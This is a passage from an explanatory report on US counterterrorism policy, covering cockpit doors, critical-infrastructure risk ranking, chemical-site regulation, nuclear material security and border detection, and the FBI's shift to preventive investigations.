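On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The Associated Press' *Cockpit stabbing on FlyDubai plane to Tel Aviv* (2026) lists a similar case from November 2013, in which the pilot of a Mozambique Airlines flight locked the door while his co-pilot was in the toilet, then crashed in Namibia, killing 33.

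A hardened cockpit door also keeps rescuers out. Stewart and Mueller noted that it could protect attackers who reached the cockpit, but they did not estimate the cost of this. At the $6.5 million per life that they use elsewhere, the deaths on the Germanwings flight represent a loss of nearly $1 billion. Hardened doors cost airlines serving the United States an estimated $300 million to $500 million over ten years, so one such crash can cost more than the doors. That loss is still smaller than the doors' benefit if they prevent even one attack on the scale of the World Trade Center.

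The same weakness nearly led to a disaster on 30 September 2026, when a flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain with the cockpit's emergency axe on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv. Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates allege that he meant to crash the plane into a terminal at Ben Gurion Airport and took the idea from the September 11 attacks. *Omani flydubai co-pilot planned 911-style suicide attack on Israel flight, says UAE* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he had met every security requirement for the job, although investigators later found signs of extremism going back to 2017.

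The Flydubai captain said he had struggled to open the cockpit door so that others could help (EconoTimes, *Flydubai Captain Recounts Attack as Passenger's Control Claim Remains Unresolved*, 2026). Passengers, a cabin crew member and an off-duty pilot then restrained the co-pilot, and everyone on board survived. The boarding checks had failed, and the people in the cabin could help only once the door was open.

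Screening does much less harm to each person but affects far more people. Mueller and Stewart estimated that the time passengers spent in airport queues in 2009 was worth $10 billion, about eight times the yearly cost of air marshals. Delays also lead some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying, and they put the cost of the resulting road deaths at $3 billion. At $6.5 million per life, that would be about 460 deaths in a year, three times as many as in the Germanwings crash. The number is uncertain because some of those travellers may have driven out of fear of flying, not because of the queues.

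### The position in 2026

Congress ordered secondary cockpit barriers in 2018, but only for new aircraft. The FAA (2023) issued the rule five years later, then delayed the August 2025 deadline by a year after airlines complained that the agency had not certified any barrier design (AVweb, *FAA Delays Secondary Cockpit Barrier Mandate*). The requirement took effect on 25 August 2026, with few exemptions (Kirby, 2026, *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits*). The barrier must delay an intruder for at least five seconds, to give the crew time to close and lock the door (Airways).

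Stewart and Mueller's 5 points are for a fleet with a barrier on every aircraft, so most of the benefit is still to come. The Air Line Pilots Association expects US airlines to have received just over 150 new aircraft with barriers by the end of 2026. United voluntarily fitted barriers to its 500 aircraft in 2004. Even if all of those were still flying, the two groups would make up about a tenth of a fleet of 6,000. The union wants the FAA to require barriers on older aircraft too.

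Congress has not followed the paper's advice to double the budget for armed pilots. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $26.8 million for armed pilots and crew training combined in its summary of the homeland security bill for 2027. Armed pilots alone received about $22 million in 2011, so the new sum is probably smaller after inflation. Neither this summary nor House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*, on the 2026 bill, gives a separate figure for air marshals.

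In July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security stopped requiring passengers to remove their shoes at checkpoints. The 2026 bill included $300 million for scanners that produce three-dimensional images of carry-on bags. The TSA has about 65,000 employees, but the Washington Examiner's *TSA proposes over 8,000 job cuts to Congress in new budget* reports that the agency's 2027 budget proposal provides for only 53,199 positions. The White House also wants to begin privatising part of the agency's work. Screeners had to work without pay during government shutdowns in October 2025 and from February 2026. Hundreds resigned, and passengers at some airports queued for hours.

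## Protecting critical infrastructure in the United States

Critical infrastructure is far more varied than airliners, which are similar enough for one rule about cockpit doors to cover nearly all of them. American law defines it as physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government divides it into 16 sectors, including water, energy, financial services and chemicals. The chemical sector alone has about 45,000 sites that make, use or store hazardous chemicals, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

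Private companies own most of this infrastructure, so the government has to persuade, pay or compel them to protect it. An attack on one sector can also harm others. For example, an attack that causes a long power cut also stops water pumps, telephone networks and petrol stations.

### The presidential directives

President Clinton issued a directive in 1998 on attacks that could spread through whole sectors. After September 2001 the emphasis moved towards physical sites and terrorism. In December 2003 President George W. Bush issued *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-7*, which told federal agencies to identify the country's critical infrastructure, rank it and protect it from terrorist attack. Bush accepted that the government could not protect everything fully, as Digital Watch's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7* notes, so decisions about what to protect most depended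 heavily on the ranking.

The directive gave the Department of Homeland Security a year to write a national plan. The department missed the deadline and did not publish the final National Infrastructure Protection Plan until 2006. An earlier draft set out five steps: identify the infrastructure, assess its vulnerabilities, rank it, protect it and measure the results.

President Obama replaced HSPD-7 in 2013 with Presidential Policy Directive 21, which covered natural disasters as well as attacks and called for better information sharing. In April 2024 President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 required the federal agency responsible for each sector to assess that sector's risks and recommend specific measures. For eight of the 16 sectors, that agency is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Presidential directives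 bind federal agencies but not private owners, so most protection remained voluntary.

### Ranking sites by risk

Analysts commonly rank sites with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the chance that someone attacks the site in a given year, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Break-even analysis uses similar quantities but solves for the threat.

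Suppose a chemical plant faces a 2 per cent yearly chance of attack, and a railway station 1 per cent. An attack on the plant would have a 50 per cent chance of success and would cost $4 billion if it succeeded. An attack on the station would have an 80 per cent chance of success and would cost $2 billion. The plant has the higher risk, so the government pays for fences and guards there, which reduce its vulnerability (the chance that an attack succeeds) from 50 to 10 per cent.

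| Yearly risk | Plant | Station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plant is hardened | 0.02 × 0.5 × $4bn = $40m | 0.01 × 0.8 × $2bn = $16m | $56m |
| Afterwards, if the threat stays the same | 0.02 × 0.1 × $4bn = $8m | $16m | $24m |
| Afterwards, if the plant's attackers switch to the station | $0 | 0.03 × 0.8 × $2bn = $48m | $48m |

If the threat stays the same, the fences and guards save $32 million a year. If the attackers switch to the station, the saving is only $8 million. At a cost of $20 million a year, the project would look worthwhile to anyone who assumed a constant threat, but it would lose money if the attackers switched. The same assumption can also understate the saving, which would be $40 million if the plant's attackers gave up altogether.

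The formula is flawed because it treats threat as a fixed property of a site, when attackers choose targets partly by how vulnerable they are. For this reason, the National Research Council committee that reviewed the department's methods in 2010 objected to multiplying the three terms. The problem does not arise with floods and storms, because a site's vulnerability does not affect how likely they are to strike it.

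### The National Asset Database

Any ranking also needs a list of sites. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) describes how the department tried to make one. In the summer of 2003, its staff chose 160 assets where an attack could do harm on a national scale. Under pressure from Congress for a ranked list, they expanded it to 1,849 later that year. The department then asked the states for more, and by January 2006 the database had 77,069 entries, including Old MacDonald's petting zoo, the Mule Day Parade and a flea market.

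State totals had little to do with risk. Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than any other state, while New York had 5,687 and California 3,212. California entered the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system as one item, but New York listed 739 stations. New York also accounted for only 2 per cent of the country's banking and finance entries, which put it between North Dakota and Missouri.

The department's instructions to the states caused much of the problem. It gave them little guidance in 2003. In 2004 it sent clearer criteria, but it also encouraged them to submit anything they thought important, and it kept every submission. The database marked 11,018 assets as nationally significant and 32,631 as not, with the rest undecided. Some states were too selective. Florida, for example, left out its schools, although they serve as shelters in natural disasters.

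The department replied that the database was only an inventory from which it drew shorter lists, including one of about 2,200 critical assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure: The National Asset Database*. That explains why the database included the petting zoo, but the Inspector General's more serious criticism was that it was not complete enough to guide spending. The department had also ranked the earlier list of 1,849 assets, then decided the ranking was unreliable. Because the database recorded individual assets but not the systems connecting them, it could not show how a failure would spread.

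### Dividing the grants

In October 2001 Congress guaranteed every state at least 0.75 per cent of the main federal grant for state preparedness. For Wyoming, that was more than four times its share of the US population. Together with the shares for Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the smaller territories, these guarantees committed about 40 per cent of the money regardless of risk, so even a perfect list of critical infrastructure would not have determined where all of it went.

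Guaranteeing each state a share of the money made political sense, because every senator could secure some for their state. The 9/11 Commission wanted Congress to distribute the money by risk and vulnerability alone. In 2007 Congress kept the guarantee but roughly halved it.

Grants that were meant to be allocated according to risk also caused disputes. In 2006 the department cut New York City's grant under its programme for large urban areas by about 40 per cent. Military.com's *DHS "Critical Infrastructure"* (2006) attributed that year's questionable allocations partly to the asset database. A department official told the Congressional Research Service that the database supported grant decisions but did not drive them.

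### Why owners may spend too little

A private owner weighs the cost of security against only the company's own losses. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant would bear $400 million of the $4 billion loss, and neighbours, customers and the government would bear the rest. If the threat stays the same, the new fences and guards save $32 million a year in total but only $3.2 million for the owner, so an owner who considers only profit would not pay $5 million for them. The share that falls on others can be large, since more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a site that uses high-risk chemicals.

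Owners have their own reasons to guard chemicals, such as theft and lawsuits. They can even spend more than is best for the public, as governments can when hardening diverts attackers to an ally. If attackers switch from the plant to the station, the plant's owner saves $4 million a year, but the station's passengers are in more danger.

The government has tried several remedies. The Buffer Zone Protection Program used local plans to extend protection beyond a site's fence into the surrounding community. CISA offers owners free advice, exercises and tests of their computer networks, which makes security cheaper but leaves the decision to them. A 2022 law requires infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks and ransom payments, which would at least show the government where attacks are happening. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule and sent it for White House review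 a year later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The government made security compulsory at the most dangerous chemical sites.

### Regulating chemical sites

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began in 2007. Officials selected sites mainly by the quantity and concentration of dangerous chemicals they held. This test was much clearer than the one the states had for the asset database. By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 sites, 7 per cent of the total.

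Each site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fences, access and computer security. The standards specified the required result and let the owner choose how to achieve it. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and CISA could order an owner to correct faults. These rules hardened the sites and also controlled weapon materials at the source, because terrorists could use some of the chemicals to make explosives.

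CISA also checked about 500,000 people who had access to sensitive areas against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 on the list. The checks cost about $500,000 a year for some eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. This would be a small price for stopping an attack from inside a chemical plant, but being on the list does not prove that someone is planning one.

There is less evidence about how much safer the sites became. According to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*, CISA said that it had improved their security by around 60 per cent, but this is the agency's assessment of its own programme. The article reports that CISA also said about a third of its visits found gaps, which suggests that owners had missed or ignored faults. An earlier GAO evaluation, which HSToday summarised, found that the department had improved its selection of sites since 2013 but needed to measure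 how much the programme reduced their vulnerability. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) called for better oversight of the sites' cybersecurity.

### After the lapse of July 2023

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, so owners no longer had to follow their security plans. Within months CISA estimated that hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed and that about 41,000 people had gained access to dangerous chemicals without a watchlist check, HSToday reported. If these people matched the watchlist at the earlier rate of 13 in 500,000, about one of them would have been on it.

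Matt Fridley, who oversees security at the chemical distributor Brenntag, told Quartz that a company its size would keep its plans in place, but that others under financial pressure might drop theirs. Nobody has shown whether any did. CISA officials told GAO in June 2026 that they had not assessed how the lapse affected security, and the agency no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could review.

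Even an owner willing to pay for vetting cannot search the watchlist, so underinvestment does not explain the gap in vetting. CISA and the companies and trade associations that GAO interviewed all considered this gap the most serious security problem since the lapse. In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA develop a voluntary scheme, but the department rejected the recommendation, pointing out that the legal framework for the old checks had expired.

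Voluntary protection has not had a fair test as a replacement for CFATS. After CFATS lapsed, CISA expanded ChemLock, a programme of free site assessments, training and exercises. But CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, and the agency stopped most of the on-site assessments. The administration's 2026 budget, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2026), proposed ending ChemLock. The administration's 2027 budget would abolish the 223 positions in the inspection programme, and Congress has not restored CFATS.

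### CISA and the states in 2026

MeriTalk reported that CISA's staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 by June 2026. Some employees were laid off, and others resigned during a 76-day shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

The 2027 budget proposal would remove another 867 positions from CISA and leave 2,865, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many posts are vacant, so CISA would still have more positions than it now has staff. The proposal would cut $386 million, though CyberScoop found figures of $361 million and $707 million in other budget documents, possibly because they start from different baselines. CISA would carry out about 60 per cent fewer tests in which its staff try to break into infrastructure companies' networks. The centre that models risks across sectors would lose most of its budget.

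Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that he wanted to hire about 600 more people at CISA, and by September about 250 people had tentative job offers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

In *Executive Order 14239* (2025), President Trump declared that states, local governments and individuals manage preparedness best, and ordered a review of Biden's 2024 memorandum. In September 2026 CISA's draft assessment of chemical risks was still on hold because of that review. The last documented assessment dates from 2015. The order also called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days. The White House released it a year late, on 24 June 2026 (IANS, *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats*).

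Local officials often know their own sites best. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, argued that Boston and Kansas City have different security concerns and should be able to organise around them. The 2027 budget would add 53 state cybersecurity coordinators but remove 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities.

Power lines and pipelines cross state borders, so some of the benefit of protecting them goes to neighbouring states, and a state may underinvest just as a private owner does. States may also lack the information to set national priorities. The Inspector General found in 2006 that states' lists varied partly because states did not understand which systems were critical to the country as a whole.

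## Nuclear material: guarding it at the source or detecting it at borders

Far fewer places hold the material for a nuclear bomb than hold hazardous chemicals. A bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain the chain reaction behind a nuclear explosion. In practice this is plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, compared with less than 1 per cent in natural uranium. Producing either takes large industrial plants that no terrorist group has come close to building, so a group would have to steal or buy the material. Controlling material at the source therefore suits nuclear weapons unusually well.

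A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, without a nuclear explosion. A crude nuclear bomb could kill hundreds of thousands of people, according to GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016). A dirty bomb would probably kill few, though contaminating a city centre could cost billions of dollars. Hospitals and factories use materials that could go into a dirty bomb, such as caesium and cobalt, so nobody can guard them all as closely as a weapons store.

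Governments can sometimes replace those materials instead. For example, hospitals can irradiate blood with X-ray machines rather than caesium devices. By the end of 2025 the United States had eliminated 389 of its 436 caesium devices, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, and Congress wants the rest gone by the end of 2027.

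### Securing and removing the material

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left about 30,000 nuclear weapons spread across four new states. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, feared that someone would steal or sell the weapons. Congress adopted their proposal to spend up to $400 million of the Pentagon's budget to help transport, store and destroy them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes.

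By May 2013 the Nunn-Lugar programme had deactivated 7,616 warheads and improved security at 24 weapons storage sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022). It had also made more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer storage or destruction and found civilian work for over 22,000 weapons scientists. Some of its other results, such as the destruction of 498 missile silos, were arms control and did little to prevent terrorism.

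For 2013, the Obama administration requested about $880 million for all threat reduction work in the former Soviet states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. That was less than the $1.2 billion a year the United States was spending on air marshals.

The largest single reduction came from a 1993 agreement under which Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from its warheads into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States over twenty years. The initial price estimate was about $12 billion, or $24,000 per kilogram of HEU. American power companies bought the fuel, so taxpayers did not bear most of the cost.

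Civilian research reactors were a smaller but more scattered risk. Many ran on HEU, often at universities with much less security than a weapons site. Converting a reactor to fuel below the 20 per cent threshold ends its need for new HEU and allows the old fuel to be removed. Maintaining the reactor's performance is difficult and can require a denser fuel. At Kyoto University this took a decade of work with French and South Korean partners. The university's reactor was the 111th reactor or isotope plant that the United States had helped to convert or confirmed as shut since 1978, according to *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs this work.

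NNSA also removes nuclear material. In May 2026 it announced the removal of 13.5 kg of uranium from a Venezuelan reactor, which left the country with no enriched uranium (NNSA, 2026). The fuel had been surplus since the reactor finished its research in 1991. Once the two governments were cooperating, the team removed it less than six weeks after its first visit.

Since 1996 NNSA and its predecessors have removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium from dozens of countries. Not all of those countries have been cleared. Venezuela and Uzbekistan have given up all their HEU, but Norway still has some, which the agency plans to dilute there.

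The weight of material removed is a poor measure of how much the risk fell. Nearly a tenth of the total, almost 700 kg, came from Britain, a nuclear-armed state with long experience of guarding such material. A few kilograms at a neglected reactor may have posed a greater risk.

### Detecting material at borders

The United States began installing radiation portals at seaports and land crossings in the 2003 financial year, and had almost 1,400 by 2016. A lorry drives slowly through the portal, between two large fixed detectors. If they sound an alarm, the lorry goes through a second portal to confirm the reading. The portals can detect radiation but not identify its source, so an officer then does that with a handheld device.

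Weapons uranium is harder to detect than many other radioactive materials. Atoms give off radiation when they decay, and half of any quantity of uranium-235 takes 700 million years to decay, compared with 30 years for the caesium in hospital devices. Gram for gram, the caesium is tens of millions of times more radioactive. Most of the radiation from weapons uranium is also low in energy. A radiation portal is therefore better suited to finding a stolen hospital source than the material for a nuclear bomb.

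Officials can set the portals to react to fainter radiation, but then they produce more false positives, flagging harmless cargo such as granite, cat litter, fertiliser and bananas, which are all slightly radioactive. The resulting inspections cost the customs service millions of dollars and take thousands of hours a year, according to Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016).

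The Department of Homeland Security hoped to solve the problem with the Advanced Spectroscopic Portal, which would identify the source as well as detect it. The department planned to spend $2 billion to $3 billion. Congress withheld the money for full production until the department could certify a significant improvement. Among other things, the new portal had to send at least 80 per cent fewer lorries with naturally radioactive cargo for a second inspection.

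The machine failed its field tests in 2009 and 2010. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) reports that cat litter and granite still set off too many alarms, and that the machine sometimes would not start or run for a full day of tests. The department cancelled the programme in October 2011.

Adjusting the existing portals was cheaper and worked better. A government laboratory worked out settings that made them less sensitive to natural radiation, and the customs service began applying these settings across the country. The department still wanted better machines for its busiest ports, but GAO later found that the new machines were more than three years late and gave more false alarms in tests than the existing portals.

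### The law on scanning containers

In 2007 Congress went further and required radiation detectors and imaging machines to check every US-bound container before it left a foreign port. Imaging, with X-rays or gamma rays, shows the shape and density of the contents. Scanning abroad was meant to find a bomb before it reached the United States, since detecting it in an American port might be too late.

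CBO's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* estimated that scanning equipment at all 453 ports that load containers for the United States would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years. Using only the 121 busiest ports would cost $12 billion to $22 billion. Even the lowest estimate averages $1.2 billion a year, more than four times what the Energy Department received in 2026 to convert reactors, remove material and secure nuclear sites abroad. The plan would also need the consent of more than 100 countries, some of which might demand the same checks on American exports.

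The government never met the original 2012 deadline. The law allows the department to postpone it by two years at a time, and by 2016 the department had moved it to 2018. FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* quotes a report attached to the department's 2010 funding, in which members of Congress accepted that full scanning was not feasible for the time being and would take resources from other work. The requirement is still in the U.S. Code.

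US customs officers check arriving containers for radiation and take images of the roughly 5 per cent that they consider high risk. They also work at 61 foreign ports, where they can ask the local authorities to examine a suspicious container, or they can order a ship not to load it. GAO reported in January 2025 that these ports had handled 72 per cent of US-bound cargo by volume, but the share inspected there is much lower.

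### Why coverage matters as much as sensitivity

A simple calculation shows how theft prevention compares with detection. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing enough material for a bomb, and would always get it into the country if there were no detectors. A government can either halve the chance of theft or install detectors. The detectors would catch 60 per cent of the material that passes them (their sensitivity), but only 40 per cent of smuggled material would take a route that has one (their coverage). Then

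yearly risk = chance of theft × (1 − coverage × sensitivity)

| Measure | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| Halve theft at every site | 2% × 0.5 = 1% |
| Install the detectors | 2% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 1.52% |
| Make those detectors perfect | 2% × (1 − 0.4 × 1) = 1.2% |
| Double their coverage instead | 2% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 1.04% |
| Install the detectors, but half the smugglers on covered routes switch | 2% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 1.76% |

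Halving theft is about twice as effective as installing the detectors. Even perfect detectors on these routes would be less effective than halving theft, because 60 per cent of the material would never pass one. The formula multiplies coverage by sensitivity, so doubling either has the same effect, and a low value for one limits the benefit of improving the other.

Smugglers can also avoid detectors by changing routes, which is another example of displacement. CBO noted that scanning containers would leave other routes into the country uncovered and might make them more attractive. CBO could not say how much the plan would reduce nuclear smuggling.

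Guarding material at the source also depends on coverage. If the government could improve security only at sites with 60 per cent of the risk, halving theft there would reduce the total risk from 2 to 1.4 per cent, only slightly better than the detectors. The gain would be even smaller if thieves turned to the other sites. Guarding at the source is clearly better only where the defender can secure most of the material.

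### What detectors add

Better guards cannot recover material that is already missing. The trade journal NEI Magazine reports that about 400 of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material reported since 1993 took place during transport, and that the material is still missing in more than 59 per cent of those cases (roughly 240). Most of the missing items are industrial or medical sources, so this argument for detection at borders is much stronger for dirty bombs than for nuclear weapons.

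Detectors also give the authorities a second chance after a theft, which is the purpose of layered defence. In the example, using both measures reduces the risk to 0.76 per cent. The detectors then remove 0.24 percentage points, instead of the 0.48 they would remove alone. Better security at the source therefore makes the cost of detectors harder to justify.

Border detectors may also deter theft, because stolen material is worth less to a thief who doubts that anyone can deliver it. This deterrent effect also depends on coverage, since a thief who knows of an unguarded route has less reason to doubt delivery.

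### What the seizure records show

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, collects reports from 145 countries of lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Of these, 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and the intent was unclear in another 24 per cent. Many of the rest were mistakes, such as a radioactive source thrown out with scrap metal. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents, of which three probably involved trafficking or malicious use.

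Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon involved grams. A few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994. The lack of kilogram seizures since then fits the view that security at the source has improved since the Soviet collapse, but the records include only what the authorities found and chose to report. Russia's economic recovery may also have given guards and scientists less reason to steal.

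Police and intelligence work appears to have found more smuggled material than border detectors. The Department of Energy says most seizures come from targeted operations and investigations, inside countries or along borders away from the official crossings. It has therefore shifted from supplying other governments with fixed portal detectors to supplying equipment for police, which typically costs a fifth as much to deploy. However, the portals may help the police by driving smugglers away from the official crossings, which narrows the search.

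Seizure records can't be used to compare control at the source with preemption or border portals, because thefts that are prevented don't lead to seizures. The records do suggest that preemption has been more productive than portals once material is missing.

### Money and cooperation in 2026

The administration's request for 2027 would raise NNSA's nonproliferation budget by only 1 per cent, to $2.39 billion, but would considerably change how the money is divided.

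| Programme, in millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing nuclear material | 38 | 38 | 69 |
| Converting reactors and supplying uranium | 143 | 143 | 118 |
| Securing nuclear sites abroad | 65 | 86 | 61 |
| Securing and replacing radioactive sources | 246 | 258 | 193 |
| Detecting smuggling abroad | 181 | 181 | 136 |
| Counterterrorism and counterproliferation | 507 | 498 | 651 |

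Funding for removal rises most in percentage terms, but the target for the year is only 15 kg, and part of the increase is for equipment to collect spent fuel at short notice. The largest increase in dollars goes to the programme whose teams find and disable nuclear devices and trace where material came from.

The department says it cut site security and radioactive sources because Congress gave it more than it asked for in 2026, and some of that money will pay for work in 2027. This explains most of the fall in site security. It is less convincing for radioactive sources, where the request is also more than a fifth below the 2025 figure. By July 2026 the armed services committees of both houses had backed the requested total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

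Congress also broke up the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The customs service took over the office's radiation portals, and the federal disaster agency took over its training. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thought both moves sensible but expected the work to lose influence because a coordinator now leads it instead of an assistant secretary.

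In May 2025 President Trump halted most of a US programme to dilute and bury surplus weapons plutonium. The Energy Department has since identified 19.7 tonnes that companies could use as reactor fuel. Burning the plutonium in a reactor would make it much harder to use in a weapon, but it would first have to be moved to commercial plants, which would need to guard it.

The biggest gap is in Russia. Its government declined to renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement in 2012 and accepted a narrower one in 2013, but cooperation broke down after Russia annexed Crimea. Dvorkin (2015) dates the programme's complete end to a decision announced in late 2014. Russia and the United States continued removing highly enriched uranium from other countries for a time. Together they hold about 80 per cent of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, and the United States no longer has a programme to help secure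 Russia's share.

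## The FBI's move from solving crimes to preventing attacks

The FBI leads terrorism investigations inside the United States, but before September 2001 it mostly pursued people for crimes they had already committed.

A criminal case begins with evidence of a crime, such as a bombing. Agents know what happened and try to find out who did it. A preventive inquiry may begin with a tip that a man has praised a terrorist group online. He may have broken no law, but agents have to judge whether he will attack anyone. Even if they are right to clear him, he may turn to violence later.

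### New powers and priorities

Robert Mueller became the FBI's director a week before the September 11 attacks. Soon after them, he told the heads of its field offices that they had one set of priorities: "Stop the next attack." The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation and Terrorism Investigations* (2014) describes the changes that followed.

Congress first removed "the wall", which limited how far intelligence and criminal investigators could work together. A 1978 law lets agents wiretap suspected foreign spies and terrorists under looser rules than those for criminal cases. The government had to certify that collecting foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the wiretap, which the Justice Department took to mean the primary purpose, and the department restricted cooperation with criminal investigators accordingly. In August 2001, FBI headquarters cited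 the wall when it kept a criminal investigator in New York out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that the officials involved had misunderstood the rules. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 required only that intelligence be "a significant purpose", so intelligence and criminal investigators could share what they knew.

The FBI also expanded its Joint Terrorism Task Forces, local units in which its agents work with police and other federal agencies. There were 26 in 1999 and more than 100 by 2014.

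The FBI took many of the agents for this work from other investigations. In May 2002 Mueller moved more than 500 agents to counterterrorism, most of them from drug cases, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization*. The documentary series Frontline reported that the FBI opened 28,331 fewer criminal cases in the 2004 financial year than in 2000, a fall of 45 per cent. Counterterrorism budgets do not record the criminal investigations given up for preemption.

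The Attorney General's guidelines, a Justice Department policy, determine when the FBI may investigate someone. The department first issued them in 1976, after Congress exposed FBI spying on civil rights and antiwar groups. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft allowed agents to attend public events and search the internet for signs of terrorism without any lead. In 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey went further and created the assessment, an inquiry that agents can open without facts pointing to wrongdoing.

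### Three levels of inquiry

The 2008 guidelines are still in force. Each level requires more evidence than the one before and gives agents more power.

| Level | Evidence required | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An authorised purpose and a clear objective, but no particular facts | Searching records, interviews, informants, following people in public, subpoenas for the names behind phone and email accounts |
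| Preliminary investigation | Any information or allegation that points to a crime or threat | Also undercover operations and lie detector tests, but not wiretaps or searches that need a warrant |
| Full investigation | Specific facts that reasonably indicate a crime or threat | All lawful methods, including wiretaps and searches that a court approves |

GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) gives an example from the FBI's manual of how little agents need to open an assessment. A marina owner reports that five Middle Eastern men have rented a boat for three days and asked for charts. These facts alone do not justify an assessment, because nothing suggests a crime or a threat. If the men also asked the owner to circle the military bases and nuclear power plants on the charts, agents may open one.

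The manual forbids assessments based on groundless speculation, or solely on a person's race, religion or exercise of free speech. Agents may still consider someone's opinions alongside other facts.

### How many assessments lead to an investigation

The New York Times obtained FBI figures for assessments opened between March 2009 and March 2011, and emptywheel's *In Last Two Years, FBI Developed Intrusive Files on 77,100 Innocent Americans* quotes them.

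| Subject | Opened | Closed by May 2011 | Led to an investigation | Share of those opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism or spying | 42,888 | 41,056 | 1,986 | 4.6% |
| Ordinary crime | 39,437 | 36,044 | 1,329 | 3.4% |
| Total | 82,325 | 77,100 | 3,315 | 4.0% |

The FBI's figures for the first months of the new rules show a similar yield, with 11,667 assessments leading to 427 investigations. The figures, reproduced in emptywheel's *Are 95% of People Investigated Under New Guidelines Innocent* (2011), do not separate terrorism from spying.

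An allegation is enough to open a preliminary investigation, and the figures do not include how many investigations ended in charges, so they do not establish that 4 per cent of the people assessed were dangerous. The emptywheel headline wrongly suggests that the number of closed assessments equals the number of innocent people. Some assessments concern groups, and some probably closed because they had become investigations.

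One would also expect a low yield from a system for checking tips, because most tips are wrong. Valerie Caproni, then the FBI's general counsel, argued that assessments protected privacy, because agents would previously have opened many of them as preliminary investigations, which gave agents greater powers. Michael German, a former FBI agent then at the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that the bureau was looking into too many people. Frontline's *The FBI Files* reports both views. German also pointed out that the FBI keeps records of assessments, so an assessment can affect someone even after the bureau has cleared them.

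More recent assessments have led to investigations more often. GAO found that the FBI turned 14 per cent of about 124,000 assessments of people, groups and activities into investigations between 2018 and 2024. It opened about 18,000 assessments a year, compared with about 41,000 a year in the earlier period. Agents may have become more selective about which tips to pursue, but the two sets of figures may not count the same things, because the FBI began assessing ordinary criminal threats in its terrorism tip system in 2018.

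### Stings and entrapment

Acting early creates a problem in court, because the suspect may not yet have committed a serious crime. Prosecutors can charge a lesser offence, or agents can run a sting. The Congressional Research Service calls the first the "Al Capone" approach, after the gangster who went to prison for tax evasion.

In a typical sting, an informant or undercover agent befriends the suspect and poses as a member of a terrorist group. If the suspect talks about an attack, the agent offers help and eventually supplies a bomb that cannot explode. The FBI arrests the suspect when he tries to set it off. By then agents have recorded him attempting mass murder, which is much better evidence than angry talk. The FBI also controls the timing, so it can wait until it has enough evidence to convict him and still stop him before he hurts anyone.

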